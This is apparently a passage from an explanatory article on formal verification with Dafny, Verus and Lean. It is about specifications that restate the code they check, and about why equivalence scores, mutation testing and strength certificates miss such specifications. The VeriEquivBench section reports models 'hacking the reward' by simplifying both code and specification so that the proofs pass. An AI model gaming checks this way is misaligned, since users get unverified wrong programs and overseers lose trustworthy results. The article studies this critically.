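# Formal specifications that restate the code they verify

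## What does a program verifier check, and what is a restating specification?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of which inputs the program may receive and which outputs are correct for them. A program verifier is software that checks such proofs and often finds much of the argument itself. It works on the code and the specification. Both should meet the requirement, which is what the user wants the program to do, usually described in ordinary language. A restating specification repeats the algorithm of the code it is used to check. The verifier accepts the code, but the proof establishes only that two versions of the same algorithm agree.

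Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, traces the idea of program proofs to work by Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra in the 1960s. The advantage of a proof over testing is that it holds for every input the specification allows, not only those somebody chose to test.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, describe a verifier's guarantee using sets. Let S be the set of input-output pairs that the specification accepts, and let p(x) be the output of program p on input x. A successful proof establishes that for every allowed input x, the pair (x, p(x)) belongs to S. The user cares about R, the set of pairs that the requirement accepts. If S contains pairs outside R, the verifier may certify a wrong program. If S lacks pairs that R contains, a correct program may fail to verify. No proof can settle whether S equals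 R, because R has no formal definition. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, concludes that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A specification has two parts. The precondition defines the allowed inputs, and the postcondition defines which outputs are correct for them. The caller must make the precondition true, and the program, which can assume the precondition holds, must make the postcondition true.

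The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives the example of a method that takes two integers x and y and returns `more`, which is x + y, and `less`, which is x − y. Its postcondition is less < x < more. Dafny rejects the method because the postcondition is false when y is zero or negative. Once the programmer adds the precondition 0 < y, Dafny can prove the postcondition without any change to the code.

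When Dafny checks code that calls a method, it ignores the method's body and uses only the postcondition. The guide illustrates this with a method for absolute values whose only postcondition is that the result y is at least 0. The usual code satisfies this, but so does a body that returns 0 for every input x. Adding the condition that y equals x or −x rules out the second body.

Loops need one more annotation. A verifier cannot know in advance how often a loop will run, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds when the loop begins and still holds after each pass. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a method that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, with a counter i and a running total s. The postcondition is s = n(n + 1)/2, and the main invariant is s = i(i + 1)/2. The proof is an ordinary induction:

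- Before the first pass i and s are both 0, and the invariant holds.
- Suppose it holds before some pass. The pass adds i + 1 to the total, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the next value of the counter.
- The loop stops when i equals n, and at that point the invariant is the postcondition.

An invariant helps with the proof but isn't part of what the method guarantees to its callers. The verifier checks the invariant too, so a false one makes the proof fail rather than letting incorrect code pass. But the verifier can't check whether the postcondition says what the programmer intended, so an error there can let incorrect code pass.

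### Dafny, Verus and Lean

In Dafny, the programmer writes preconditions after the keyword `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. Dafny turns the annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver called Z3. The programmer writes no proof for simple methods, but harder ones require finding invariants and intermediate assertions that help the solver complete the proof. Dafny can then compile the verified program to a mainstream language such as Python or Java.

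Verus does similar work for Rust, a language for low-level systems software, and also uses Z3. Verus' *Specification code, proof code, executable code* explains that every function has one of three modes. Executable functions are ordinary Rust, specification functions describe properties of programs, and proof functions establish that those properties hold. The compiler erases specification and proof functions, so they add nothing to the program's running time.

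Lean is both an interactive theorem prover and a functional programming language. The user writes a program, states a proposition about it (for example, that its output satisfies the postcondition on every valid input) and builds a proof, usually with commands called tactics that transform the goal step by step. A small kernel then checks the proof. Lean users must supply more of the proof themselves than Dafny or Verus users do, but they can prove statements that an automatic solver cannot.

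All three languages let a specification call functions, which makes restating easy. A Dafny function is a single expression, with no loops or assignments, and the verifier can unfold its definition during a proof. The Dafny guide defines the Fibonacci numbers with the textbook recursion, as a function `fib`, and then gives a faster method the postcondition `b == fib(n)`. Verus' *spec functions* has a similar example, in which an executable function finds the smallest of three numbers by updating a variable, and its postcondition equates the result with a specification function, `min3`. A postcondition of the form "result equals f(input)" takes one line and fixes the output exactly for every input. Neither language distinguishes an f that defines the problem from one that copies the solution.

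Verus can make the copy automatically. Verus' *Automatically producing a spec function for executable code* describes an attribute, `dual_spec`, that generates a specification function with the same logic as a given executable one. The Verus library's related `auto_spec` macro copies a function's body into its own specification, so a function that returns u / 2 is specified to return u / 2. Proofs about other code often need to refer to a small computation, and a specification function lets them do so. The generated specification provides no check on the computation itself.

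### Two postconditions for one maximum

The Dafny method below meets the requirement "return the largest number in a non-empty sequence" by scanning the sequence from left to right. It has two postconditions, and either could be used without the other. In Dafny, `|s|` is the length of the sequence s, and `s[..i]` is its first i elements.

```dafny
function MaxScan(s: seq<int>): int
  requires |s| > 0
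{
  if |s| == 1 then s[0]
  else
    var m := MaxScan(s[..|s|-1]);
    if s[|s|-1] > m then s[|s|-1] else m
}

method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m == MaxScan(s)                                   // restatement
  ensures m in s && forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m  // abstract
{
  m := s[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |s|
    invariant m == MaxScan(s[..i])
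    invariant m in s && forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= m
  {
    assert s[..i+1][..i] == s[..i];
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  assert s[..i] == s;
}
```

The first postcondition requires the result to equal `MaxScan(s)`. On the sequence 3, 8, 5, that function computes 3 for the first element, 8 for the first two and 8 for all three. The loop computes the same values in the same order with the same comparison, so its invariant can be that m equals `MaxScan` of the part already scanned. The second postcondition requires that m occur in the sequence and that no element exceed m, without using a scan or a running maximum.

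A restating specification, or restatement, is a specification whose postcondition repeats the algorithm of the code it checks. An abstract specification states what makes an output correct without saying how to compute it. Some papers call the abstract kind declarative. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to write Lean specifications, defines a declarative postcondition as one that characterizes correct outputs independently of how a program computes them. It also uses language models to screen out postconditions that restate a solution algorithm, a defect it labels tautology. The label is a little misleading because a restatement is not a logical tautology. For example, `m == MaxScan(s)` is false for every value of m except one.

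The two postconditions for `Max` accept exactly the same outputs, because a non-empty sequence contains only one value that no element exceeds, and `MaxScan` returns it. They therefore have equal specification strength, the term for how many wrong outputs a specification rules out. But the second is easier to check against the requirement, because a reader can compare it directly with the meaning of "largest". To judge the first, she has to trace a recursion and convince herself that it finds a maximum, which is the same reasoning she would need to review the loop without a verifier. If the programmer had typed `<` instead of `>` in both the function and the loop, both would compute the minimum and the proof of the first postcondition would still succeed.

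Whether a specification is a restatement depends on the code it specifies. `MaxScan` restates a scanning loop, but it would not restate a method that sorts the sequence and takes the last element. Similarly, `fib` does not restate the Fibonacci method mentioned above, because the method's loop carries a pair of neighbouring numbers forward while `fib` calls itself twice at each step. An equation with a function on one side is therefore a reason to look closer, but it does not by itself show that the specification is a restatement.

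Two other faults, easily confused with restating, can also make a proof worthless. One is a postcondition so weak that wrong code passes. For example, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the common elements of two arrays. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but Lahiri reports that an empty list always satisfies it. The other fault is a precondition that no input satisfies. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from another paper, in which a model declared x a natural number with 3^x = 5, making the false conclusion 3^(x+2) = 51 provable. `m == MaxScan(s)` has neither fault, because it allows every non-empty sequence and admits only one output for each.

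### Models that write all three parts

For most of its history, formal verification was slow work for specialists. According to Tan, published projects often needed three to ten lines of proof per line of code. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Tolmach and Klaus note that it took years of expert work on the specification before any proof mattered. People who spend that long on a specification have time to notice if it only restates the code.

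Language models have made the proofs much easier to produce. Breen and colleagues gave a model-based system 782 Dafny programs with the invariants and assertions removed, and it restored enough of them to verify 725. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

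Models increasingly write the specification as well. Tan describes this task, known as vericoding, as aligning code, specification and proof, each of which can fail separately. When one model writes all three, the specification may no longer be an independent check on the code. If one person writes the specification and another the code, a misreading of the requirement goes undetected only if both make it. A model that misreads the requirement is likely to repeat the mistake in both the specification and the code, and the verifier won't detect it because the two match. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype that has agents write Rust code with Verus proofs, addresses this by requiring two human reviewers to approve a plain-language record of the team's intent.

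Systems also differ in what the model is given when it writes the specification. The system in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) derives a specification from the requirement and freezes it before generating code. The system in *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) first generates C code from the requirement, then generates the specification from both. This order is meant to make proof easier, since an overly abstract specification can force the prover to reason about properties that the code does not expose. The engineering concern is sound, but addressing it this way pulls the specification towards the terms of the implementation.

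## What does a proof against a restated algorithm establish?

Let f(x) be the code's output on an allowed input x. A successful proof shows that every pair (x, f(x)) is in S, the set of pairs that the specification accepts. The user needs those pairs to be in R, the set of pairs she wants. This follows if S is a subset of R, which somebody has to judge by reading the specification.

A restating specification has the form y = g(x), where g transcribes f. S then contains one pair, (x, g(x)), for each input x, and it lies inside R only if g(x) is always a right answer, which means that g is a correct program. Since g is f in another notation, checking S against R is the same work as checking the code without a specification. The verifier proves that f meets the specification by unfolding the definitions of f and g, which gives the same expression for both.

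Part of this argument also applies to abstract specifications. If an abstract specification allows exactly one output for each input, and the code meets it, that output must be f(x). S is then the same set as before, and it lies inside R exactly when the code is correct. The difference between an abstract specification and a restated one is then how easily a person can compare the text with the requirement, as with the two postconditions for `Max`.

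A proof that two specifications agree has the same limit. For each problem in their Lean dataset, Wang and colleagues proved that a declarative postcondition agrees with a version that Lean can execute. Experts who reviewed 300 of the problems found nine errors in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

### The second-largest value

Suppose a function must return the largest value strictly below the maximum of a list with at least two distinct values. A programmer reads this as "the second-largest item", sorts the list in descending order and takes the second item. In the Dafny version below, `Insert` adds a number to a descending list and keeps the list in order, and `SortDesc` uses it to sort. Dafny counts positions from 0, so the second item of `t` is `t[1]`.

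```dafny
function Insert(x: int, s: seq<int>): (t: seq<int>)
  ensures |t| == |s| + 1
{
  if |s| == 0 || x >= s[0] then [x] + s
  else [s[0]] + Insert(x, s[1..])
}

function SortDesc(s: seq<int>): (t: seq<int>)
  ensures |t| == |s|
{
  if |s| == 0 then [] else Insert(s[0], SortDesc(s[1..]))
}

method SecondLargest(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires exists i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| && s[i] != s[j]
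  ensures r == SortDesc(s)[1]   // restatement
{
  var t := SortDesc(s);
  r := t[1];
}
```

On [5, 5, 3] the method returns 5. The right answer is 3.

The postcondition holds anyway, and the proof only substitutes `t[1]` for r and `SortDesc(s)` for t. It doesn't use any property of sorting, so it would still hold if a mistake in `Insert` reversed the order. If the code instead contained its own fast sorting routine, proving that the routine agrees with `SortDesc` would take real work, but the proof still wouldn't show whether the user wanted the second item of a sorted list.

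An abstract postcondition for the same requirement needs three clauses:

```dafny
  ensures r in s
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < |s| && r < s[k]
  ensures forall j, k :: 0 <= j < |s| && 0 <= k < |s|
            ==> !(r < s[j] < s[k])
```

The result must occur in the list. Some element must exceed it, which puts it strictly below the maximum. And no element above the result may itself be smaller than another element, so the only value above the result is the maximum. On [5, 5, 3], the clauses treat three possible results as follows:

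| Clause | r = 5 (the code's output) | r = 3 (the right answer) | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r occurs in the list | true | true | false |
| some element exceeds r | false | true | true |
| no element above r is below another element | true | true | true |

The code's output violates the second clause. The third clause isn't needed for this input, but on [9, 7, 3] it rules out 3, because 7 lies between 3 and 9.

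Besides the second clause, Dafny would probably fail to prove the other two at first, because the only facts it has about `SortDesc` are its definition and the length of its result. The programmer could fix those two by proving lemmas, for example that sorting neither adds nor removes elements. No lemma can make the second clause provable, because it is false whenever the maximum occurs twice. A failed proof doesn't always mean that the code is wrong, but here the search for the missing lemma leads to the input that breaks the code.

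The restatement also makes the bug harder to fix. Suppose the programmer changes the method to remove duplicates before sorting. It now returns 3 on [5, 5, 3], and with suitable lemmas Dafny can prove all three abstract clauses. But the old postcondition still requires `SortDesc(s)[1]`, which is 5, so Dafny rejects the corrected method, and a team that trusted its specification would conclude that the fix had introduced a bug.

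### Errors that a restatement still catches

Some of a verifier's checks don't depend on the postcondition. Dafny proves that code terminates, except in loops the programmer exempts, and that it has no runtime errors such as reading past the end of a list. In `SecondLargest`, the expression `t[1]` is safe only because the precondition guarantees two elements, and Dafny would reject the method without that precondition.

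These checks apply even to code with no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes Dafny as an intermediate step toward Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, and 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition. The proofs for samples without one cover termination and similar matters but do not constrain the answer.

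A verifier can also catch overflow when the specification follows the code. Machine integers have a largest value, while the integers in a specification are usually unbounded. Verus' *Devising Loop Invariants* defines the Fibonacci numbers recursively over unbounded natural numbers, then specifies a loop that computes them in 64-bit integers. The 94th Fibonacci number doesn't fit in 64 bits, so the loop needs a precondition that the result fits. The programmer must also show that no intermediate sum overflows. One way is to prove that the sequence never decreases, so the earlier values fit if the final one does. Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow* describes an alternative, a checked integer type that tracks the true value for the proof even after the machine value has overflowed.

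The same comparison catches mistakes in the optimisation. A loop that starts from the wrong pair of numbers, or stops one pass early, won't match the recursion. This is a good reason to verify fast code against a slow, obvious function, which can be a legitimate specification.

In general, a proof that f equals g catches any error that occurs in only one of them. If the programmer types `<` for `>` in the loop of `Max` but not in `MaxScan`, the proof fails. Slips like this tend to occur in only one version, while a programmer who misreads the requirement tends to repeat the mistake in both. A restatement is therefore a reasonable check for typing and optimisation errors, but a poor check on whether the programmer understood the requirement.

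### Why measures of strength don't detect restatement

Most research on bad specifications has focused on weak ones, for good reason. IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny, had a specification that did not require each request to take effect exactly once. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when researchers disabled the code that filters out duplicate requests, the system still verified.

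Mutation testing is a common way to measure a specification's strength. A tool makes many small changes to the code, one at a time, and runs the verifier on each changed version, or mutant, with the specification unchanged. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the verifier rejects. If many mutants pass, the specification probably leaves some of the code's behavior unconstrained.

A restatement scores very well on this test. Because it fixes one output for each input, any change to the code that alters the output for an allowed input makes the proof fail. Changing `t[1]` to `t[0]` in `SecondLargest` changes the result on [5, 3] from 3 to 5, and Dafny rejects the mutant. The corrected program, which removes duplicates, also counts as a mutant, so the score rises when Dafny rejects it too.

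Any measure of strength has this problem, not just mutation testing. Strength depends only on S, so it can't show whether the accepted outputs are the right ones, which depends on R, or whether the specification is a restatement, which depends on its wording. Even an ideal measure would score the two postconditions for `Max` the same. Two recent systems replace mutation scores with proofs, which makes the measurement much more reliable but doesn't remove this limitation.

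### The equivalence score in VeriEquivBench

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, present a benchmark of 2,389 problems, most of them from the programming-exercise site LeetCode. They wanted to grade specifications without an expert-written answer key. Their equivalence score requires Dafny to prove an implication in each direction:

- The code satisfies the specification. This is ordinary verification.
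- The specification determines the code's output. A script builds a second method that picks an arbitrary output, assumes that it satisfies the specification, calls the original method on the same input, and asserts that the two outputs are equal.

The paper illustrates the second check with a method that returns the larger of a and b, but whose only postcondition is that the result is at least a. With a = 1 and b = 2, this allows any number from 1 up, not just 2. Dafny can't prove that an arbitrary allowed value equals the method's result, so the specification gets no score.

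Many published specifications failed. In three earlier collections of verified Dafny programs, 76.22% of programs earned the score in DafnySynthesis, 61.29% in CloverBench and 43.09% in DafnyBench. A specification can fail without being weak, because Dafny sometimes cannot find a proof that exists, but the authors confirmed by hand that several of the expert-written specifications were ambiguous.

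`SecondLargest` is wrong, but with its restating postcondition it would pass and receive the equivalence score. Dafny has already proved the first implication. The second holds because the arbitrary output equals `SortDesc(s)[1]` by assumption and the method's result equals it by the postcondition, so the output and the result are equal.

Zeng and colleagues know that equivalence alone doesn't show whether the user gets what she asked for, so their evaluation has a second step. A language model, Grok-4, translates the specification back into ordinary language, and the user is supposed to compare the translation with her original request. In the experiments, a second model, Claude 4, makes this comparison instead, as an LLM judge (a language model used to accept or reject another model's output).

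They give an example that is very close to a restatement. The requirement was to count the distinct ways to arrange players in a tournament bracket. The generated code starts at 1 and doubles the count once for each player after the first, returning 2^(n−1) for n players. Its postcondition equates the count with `exponential(2, |players|-1)`, a recursive function that multiplies by 2 the same number of times. The specification describes the code exactly, but both are wrong. The code still passed 85% of the model-written unit tests for the problem. Grok-4's translation describes a tournament with a fixed bracket in which each of the n − 1 games has two possible results, and a reader can see that this is a different problem. It is less clear whether the judge detected the difference, because the verdict printed with the example, which gives a score of 5 out of 100, is about revenues at a ski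 resort and evidently belongs to another problem.

It is an open question how reliable the second step is for restatements in general. The judge approved 82.98% of Grok-4's translations in a separate test, but the specifications came from the benchmark's own collection. Those were generated under a ban on recursive definitions, so that they would not leak the implementation. A restatement is harder to translate safely. The translator is prompted to imagine the smallest program that satisfies the specification and describe the problem it solves. For `r == SortDesc(s)[1]`, the obvious program is the original one, and the obvious description is "return the second-largest element". That phrase misled the programmer in the first place, and a judge could easily accept it as a paraphrase of the requirement. This mistake is less likely in a translation of "some element exceeds r".

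The equivalence score can also push a specification towards the code. One DafnySynthesis program returns the second-smallest element of an array. When the minimum occurs twice, as in [1, 1, 3], the code returns 1. The original postcondition allowed both 1 and 3, so the program failed the equivalence check. Zeng and colleagues repaired it by adding a postcondition that the result equals the minimum whenever the minimum is repeated. The specification is now exact and matches the code. But the method's precondition requires at least two distinct values, which would be odd if a repeated minimum counted as the second-smallest value, so the intended answer may well have been 3. The check cannot show which answer was intended, because a specification requiring 3 would fail to verify against the existing code.

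Models did something similar when tested. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of newly composed problems, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 had the highest rate of solutions in which the code and specification were equivalent, at 2.65%. Many of those solutions implemented a simplified version of the problem and did not meet the user's requirement, which Zeng and colleagues call "hacking the reward". These rates are for 2025 models and are out of date. Any model trained on such a score still has an incentive to simplify the code and the specification together, because doing so makes both proofs easier.

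### Certificates of strength in DafnyCert

Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert to decide whether a specification is strong or weak and to supply evidence that anyone can recheck. They call a specification strong if it accepts exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it accepts more than one for some input.

To certify strength, the tool writes a test harness that calls the method twice on equal inputs, and Dafny must prove that the two outputs are equal. This proof is not automatic even for a deterministic method, because Dafny reasons about a call from the postcondition alone. The two results therefore stand for any two outputs that the specification accepts, so proving them equal shows that the specification accepts only one output for each input.

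To certify that a specification is weak, DafnyCert looks for a different implementation that also verifies and an input on which the two implementations disagree. One method in the VeriEquivBench collection computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. VeriEquivBench had labelled its specification strong, although the only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the body with a single line that returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462.

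The tool ran on 3,910 methods from DafnySynthesis and VeriEquivBench and certified 91.3% of them automatically. A Claude-based agent wrote certificates for all but four of the rest, and the researchers wrote those four by hand. Every certificate had to pass the same validator. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak. Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were actually weak. DafnyCert's harness automatically certified 515 of the strong specifications, compared with 453 for the equivalence check that inspired it. The older check starts from an arbitrary value, which lacks facts that Dafny attaches to a value returned by a call, such as that an array already exists in memory.

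Mutation scores did poorly by comparison. DafnyCert uses them when it finds no certificate, and classifies a specification as weak if any mutant verifies. Of 72 strong specifications in this group, 61 scored below perfect because some mutants behaved identically to the original program. And 21 weak specifications got a perfect score because none of the mutants happened to show the wrong behavior that the specification allowed.

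This improvement doesn't help with `SecondLargest`. Both calls in the harness return `SortDesc(s)[1]`, so the outputs are equal and DafnyCert would certify the specification as strong. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend only on the specification, so a specification certified as strong may still describe behaviour that doesn't match the user's intent. They found one such case in DafnySynthesis, where human annotators had labelled a specification weak but DafnyCert certified it as strong. On inspection, the specification allowed only one behaviour, which was not the one in the task description. The paper does not report whether that specification restated the code.

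Their data give little basis for estimating how often this happens. The researchers also inspected ten specifications that VeriEquivBench labeled "weak" but DafnyCert certified as strong, and all ten matched their descriptions. The sample is small, and it leaves out specifications that both rated strong, where a restatement of wrong code would go unnoticed.

Treating strength as quality is also a problem when a requirement allows several right answers. For example, a binary search might be required to return any position of a given key in a sorted list. In [2, 4, 4, 4, 9], positions 1, 2 and 3 are all correct for the key 4. The natural postcondition is that the list contains the key at the returned position. This matches the requirement exactly, but DafnyCert would classify it as weak. To make it strong without changing the code, the specification would have to determine which of the three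 positions the search reaches, which depends on how it halves the range. The easiest way to write such a specification is to restate the search. Silva and colleagues therefore claim that a certificate of weakness shows a fault only when the task has a single intended behaviour.

### Evidence from outside the code

A check that uses no information about R cannot catch a specification that restates wrong code. Vempaty and colleagues compare two kinds of check in their own system, in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes specifications, code and proofs in Dafny and a compiler translates the result to Rust.

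One purely structural check requires at least one postcondition to mention a function or predicate defined in the separate specification file. This catches code with no real postcondition, but it doesn't catch postconditions that restate the code. If `SortDesc` is in the specification file, `r == SortDesc(s)[1]` passes, while the three abstract clauses fail because they use only built-in operators. The paper acknowledges that the check can reject a meaningful postcondition.

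Every component of their system passed this check, and the verifier accepted them all. They then ran the finished programs on hidden tests. On a Rust version of MBPP, a collection of basic programming exercises, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed (11.48%). On LeetCode problems from VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%). These failures could come from a bad specification or from faults in the translation to Rust, the code that connects a program to its tests, or the tests themselves. The researchers did not separate these causes, so the results show that verified programs can fail the user's tests fairly often, but not how many failures come from the specification, or from restatement in particular.

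The other check, Post2Exe, comes from VeriContest and examines the postcondition directly. It turns the postcondition into a program that accepts or rejects an output, then runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. Given the input [5, 5, 3] and the right answer 3, the restating postcondition of `SecondLargest` compares 3 with 5 and rejects it. This exposes the error because the expected answer didn't come from the code. But if no test has a repeated maximum, the restatement accepts every right answer and passes.

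Vempaty and colleagues applied the VeriContest checks, including Post2Exe, to 1,316 verified programs that had passed their hidden tests, and only 535 (40.7%) passed. The tests suggest that the code in all 1,316 was correct, so a program that passes both the verifier and its tests can still have a specification that fails when checked on its own. A specification that restates correct code would also pass Post2Exe, because such a specification accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones. Finding the restatement requires comparing the specification's text with the code.

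## How can an abstract specification be told from a restatement?

A restatement and an abstract specification of sorting can accept exactly the same outputs. The restatement might require the result to equal `InsertionSort(s)`, while the abstract specification might require the result to be in ascending order and to contain the same integers as `s`, each the same number of times. The two accept the same outputs because a list of integers has only one such arrangement.

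Proving that an abstract specification of sorting is equivalent to a restatement of insertion sort doesn't help tell them apart, because the proof only shows that insertion sort works. The proof is still worth doing, because once someone has proved a lemma that `InsertionSort` returns the same numbers in ascending order, a reader can check the lemma's statement and ignore the function. The restatement is then about as useful as the abstract specification.

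Without that lemma, the two differ in what a reader has to check. They may also differ in origin. The author of the equation may have copied insertion sort from the code or chosen it independently, and the text can be identical either way.

### Four specifications of sorting

The Dafny method `Sort` below uses insertion sort. It sorts everything after the first number, then inserts the first number where it belongs. Any one of its four postconditions could be used without the others, and the comments name them for the rest of this section. `multiset(s)` is the collection of numbers in `s`, counting repetitions but ignoring order. `least predicate` defines a relation by clauses, and the relation holds only where finitely many uses of the clauses establish it.

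```dafny
function Insert(x: int, s: seq<int>): seq<int>
{
  if |s| == 0 || x <= s[0] then [x] + s
  else [s[0]] + Insert(x, s[1..])
}

function InsertionSort(s: seq<int>): seq<int>
{
  if |s| == 0 then [] else Insert(s[0], InsertionSort(s[1..]))
}

predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>)
{
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

function Perms(s: seq<int>): set<seq<int>>
{
  if |s| == 0 then {[]}
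  else set p, i | p in Perms(s[1..]) && 0 <= i <= |p|
         :: p[..i] + [s[0]] + p[i..]
}

least predicate InsertStep(x: int, s: seq<int>, t: seq<int>)
{
  || (|s| == 0 && t == [x])
  || (|s| > 0 && x <= s[0] && t == [x] + s)
  || (|s| > 0 && x > s[0] &&
        exists u :: InsertStep(x, s[1..], u) && t == [s[0]] + u)
}

least predicate SortStep(s: seq<int>, t: seq<int>)
{
  || (|s| == 0 && t == [])
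  || (|s| > 0 && exists u :: SortStep(s[1..], u) && InsertStep(s[0], u, t))
}

method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures r == InsertionSort(s)                    // equation
  ensures Sorted(r) && multiset(r) == multiset(s)  // properties
  ensures r in Perms(s) && Sorted(r)               // candidate list
  ensures SortStep(s, r)                           // step relation
{
  if |s| == 0 { r := []; }
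  else {
    var t := Sort(s[1..]);
    r := Insert(s[0], t);
  }
}
```

Dafny can prove the equation directly, but the other three postconditions need lemmas about `Insert`.

`Perms` builds every rearrangement of s by placing the first number at each position in each rearrangement of the rest. For [2, 1] it returns [2, 1] and [1, 2], and only [1, 2] is in ascending order. The step relation restates insertion sort in another notation. `InsertStep(x, s, t)` means that inserting x into s gives t, and its clauses follow the cases in `Insert`.

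The equation and the step relation restate the code, and the properties are abstract. The candidate list is a mixed case, because it states the right condition but applies it to a list that the specification has to build. The table compares the four on five tests a reviewer might try.

| Test | Equation | Properties | Candidate list | Step relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the result alone on one side of an equation that computes it? | yes | no | no | no |
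| Can Dafny run it to produce the output? | yes | no | yes, slowly | no |
| Does the proof only unfold definitions? | yes | no | no | nearly |
| Can merge sort verify without a proof that it equals insertion sort? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Could somebody who had not seen the code have written it? | possibly | yes | yes | unlikely |

### What the tests catch and miss

The easiest test is to look for an equation, and a script could do most of the checking. It catches `r == InsertionSort(s)` but misses the step relation. An author can also easily disguise an equation, for example by requiring that r equal every t for which `t == InsertionSort(s)`. The test also gives false positives, such as flagging `r == 60 * h` when the user asked for a conversion from hours to minutes.

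Whether a specification can run doesn't reliably show whether it is abstract. Many abstract specifications can be run to check an output but not to produce one. Dafny can't use the properties to sort a list, for example, but it can check whether one list is a sorted version of another. Wang and colleagues could directly run 35.5% of the declarative postconditions in their dataset, once Lean had a procedure for deciding each one. Most of the others quantified over an unbounded range, such as all natural numbers. A specification that copies the algorithm may also fail to run. Dafny won't compile the step relation, because its clauses require some intermediate list u to exist but give no way of finding it. A ban on runnable specifications would therefore not exclude it. CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, uses non-computable specifications for a different reason, to stop models from copying them into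 the code.

The proof is better evidence. For the equation, as for `SecondLargest`, Dafny only has to unfold definitions. The step relation needs a short induction, in which each branch of `Insert` matches a clause of `InsertStep`. Neither proof uses any fact about order. For the properties, the programmer has to prove that inserting a number into an ascending list leaves it ascending and adds only that number, which is why insertion sort works.

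But the effort of a proof also depends on the code and the problem. If the code implemented the same algorithm by sorting an array in place with nested loops, even the equation would need invariants about array positions. And a method that returns the larger of two numbers can meet an abstract postcondition with no lemmas, because the problem is easy. In AuXSpec's test set, where the postconditions are meant to be declarative, the median correctness proof was 63 lines for easy problems and 365 for hard ones. Sometimes a specification is kept close to another on purpose, to make the proof easy. Wang and colleagues tell the model that writes the executable version of a postcondition to keep it so close to the original that unfolding and matching their parts proves them equivalent. This is sensible for two forms of one specification, but the same closeness between a specification and the code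 it checks may be a sign that the specification restates the code.

Changing the algorithm is the most informative test. Suppose a programmer replaces insertion sort with merge sort, which splits the list in two, sorts each half and merges the results. She can prove the properties without mentioning insertion, by showing that merging two ascending lists gives an ascending list of all their numbers. The candidate list requires one extra lemma, that `Perms` contains every rearrangement. The equation and the step relation each require a proof that merge sort returns the same list as insertion sort. She would usually show that both return the input's numbers in ascending order and that only one such list exists, so she ends up writing the abstract specification anyway.

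This test works for a restatement in any notation, but it requires a second algorithm and a second proof. A specification can also pass because it is weak. For example, `Sorted(r)` alone accepts any sorting program, but it also accepts a program that always returns an empty list. The test also flags the Fibonacci function `fib` as a restatement, because a programmer has to prove every faster method equal to it, even though its recursion defines the problem.

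One test is whether somebody could have written the specification without seeing the code. It addresses the main worry, that both may contain the same misunderstanding, but the text alone can't show whether a specification passes. Someone who had read only the requirement might still write the equation, because every programming student learns insertion sort, and someone who had read the code might still write the properties. In their pipeline, Wang and colleagues keep the specification separate from the code by planning the algorithm only after they have accepted the specification. This prevents copying, but an author can still work out a solution and write that down as the specification. Some of their models' specifications did this, even though the models were given only a problem description and test cases.

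### AuXSpec's three classes

Wang and colleagues had thousands of generated specifications to classify, so they gave the decision to an LLM judge. The prompt contains the problem description, the constraints on the input and the specification. The judge must choose one of three verdicts:

- **Declarative:** the condition on the result is the one in the problem statement, and it ranges over the objects that the statement describes.
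- **Enumerative:** the condition is the same, but it ranges over a list of candidates that the specification builds itself.
- **Tautological:** the specification finds the result by solving the problem, using a recurrence, a table, a greedy rule or a simulation that the statement does not prescribe.

By these definitions, the properties are declarative and the candidate list is enumerative. The equation and the step relation are both tautological, because that definition includes any recurrence, even one that isn't written as an equation.

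One problem in the dataset has all three kinds of definition. Given a list of 0s, 1s and 2s, the program must count the subsequences that consist of at least one 0, then at least one 1, then at least one 2, and return the count modulo 10^9 + 7. For [0, 1, 2, 2] the answer is 3, because the 0 and the 1 can go with either 2 or with both.

In the declarative postcondition, C is the set of all sets of positions that pick out such a subsequence, and the result must be the size of C modulo 10^9 + 7. The executable version, used for testing, checks every subset of the positions (16 for this list) and counts those that qualify. The implementation reads the list once and keeps three counters, for subsequences of 0s, of 0s followed by 1s, and of all three digits in order. When it reads a 2, it doubles the last counter, since each complete subsequence can include the new 2 or skip it, and then adds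 the middle counter to it. On this list the last counter goes 0, 0, 1, 3.

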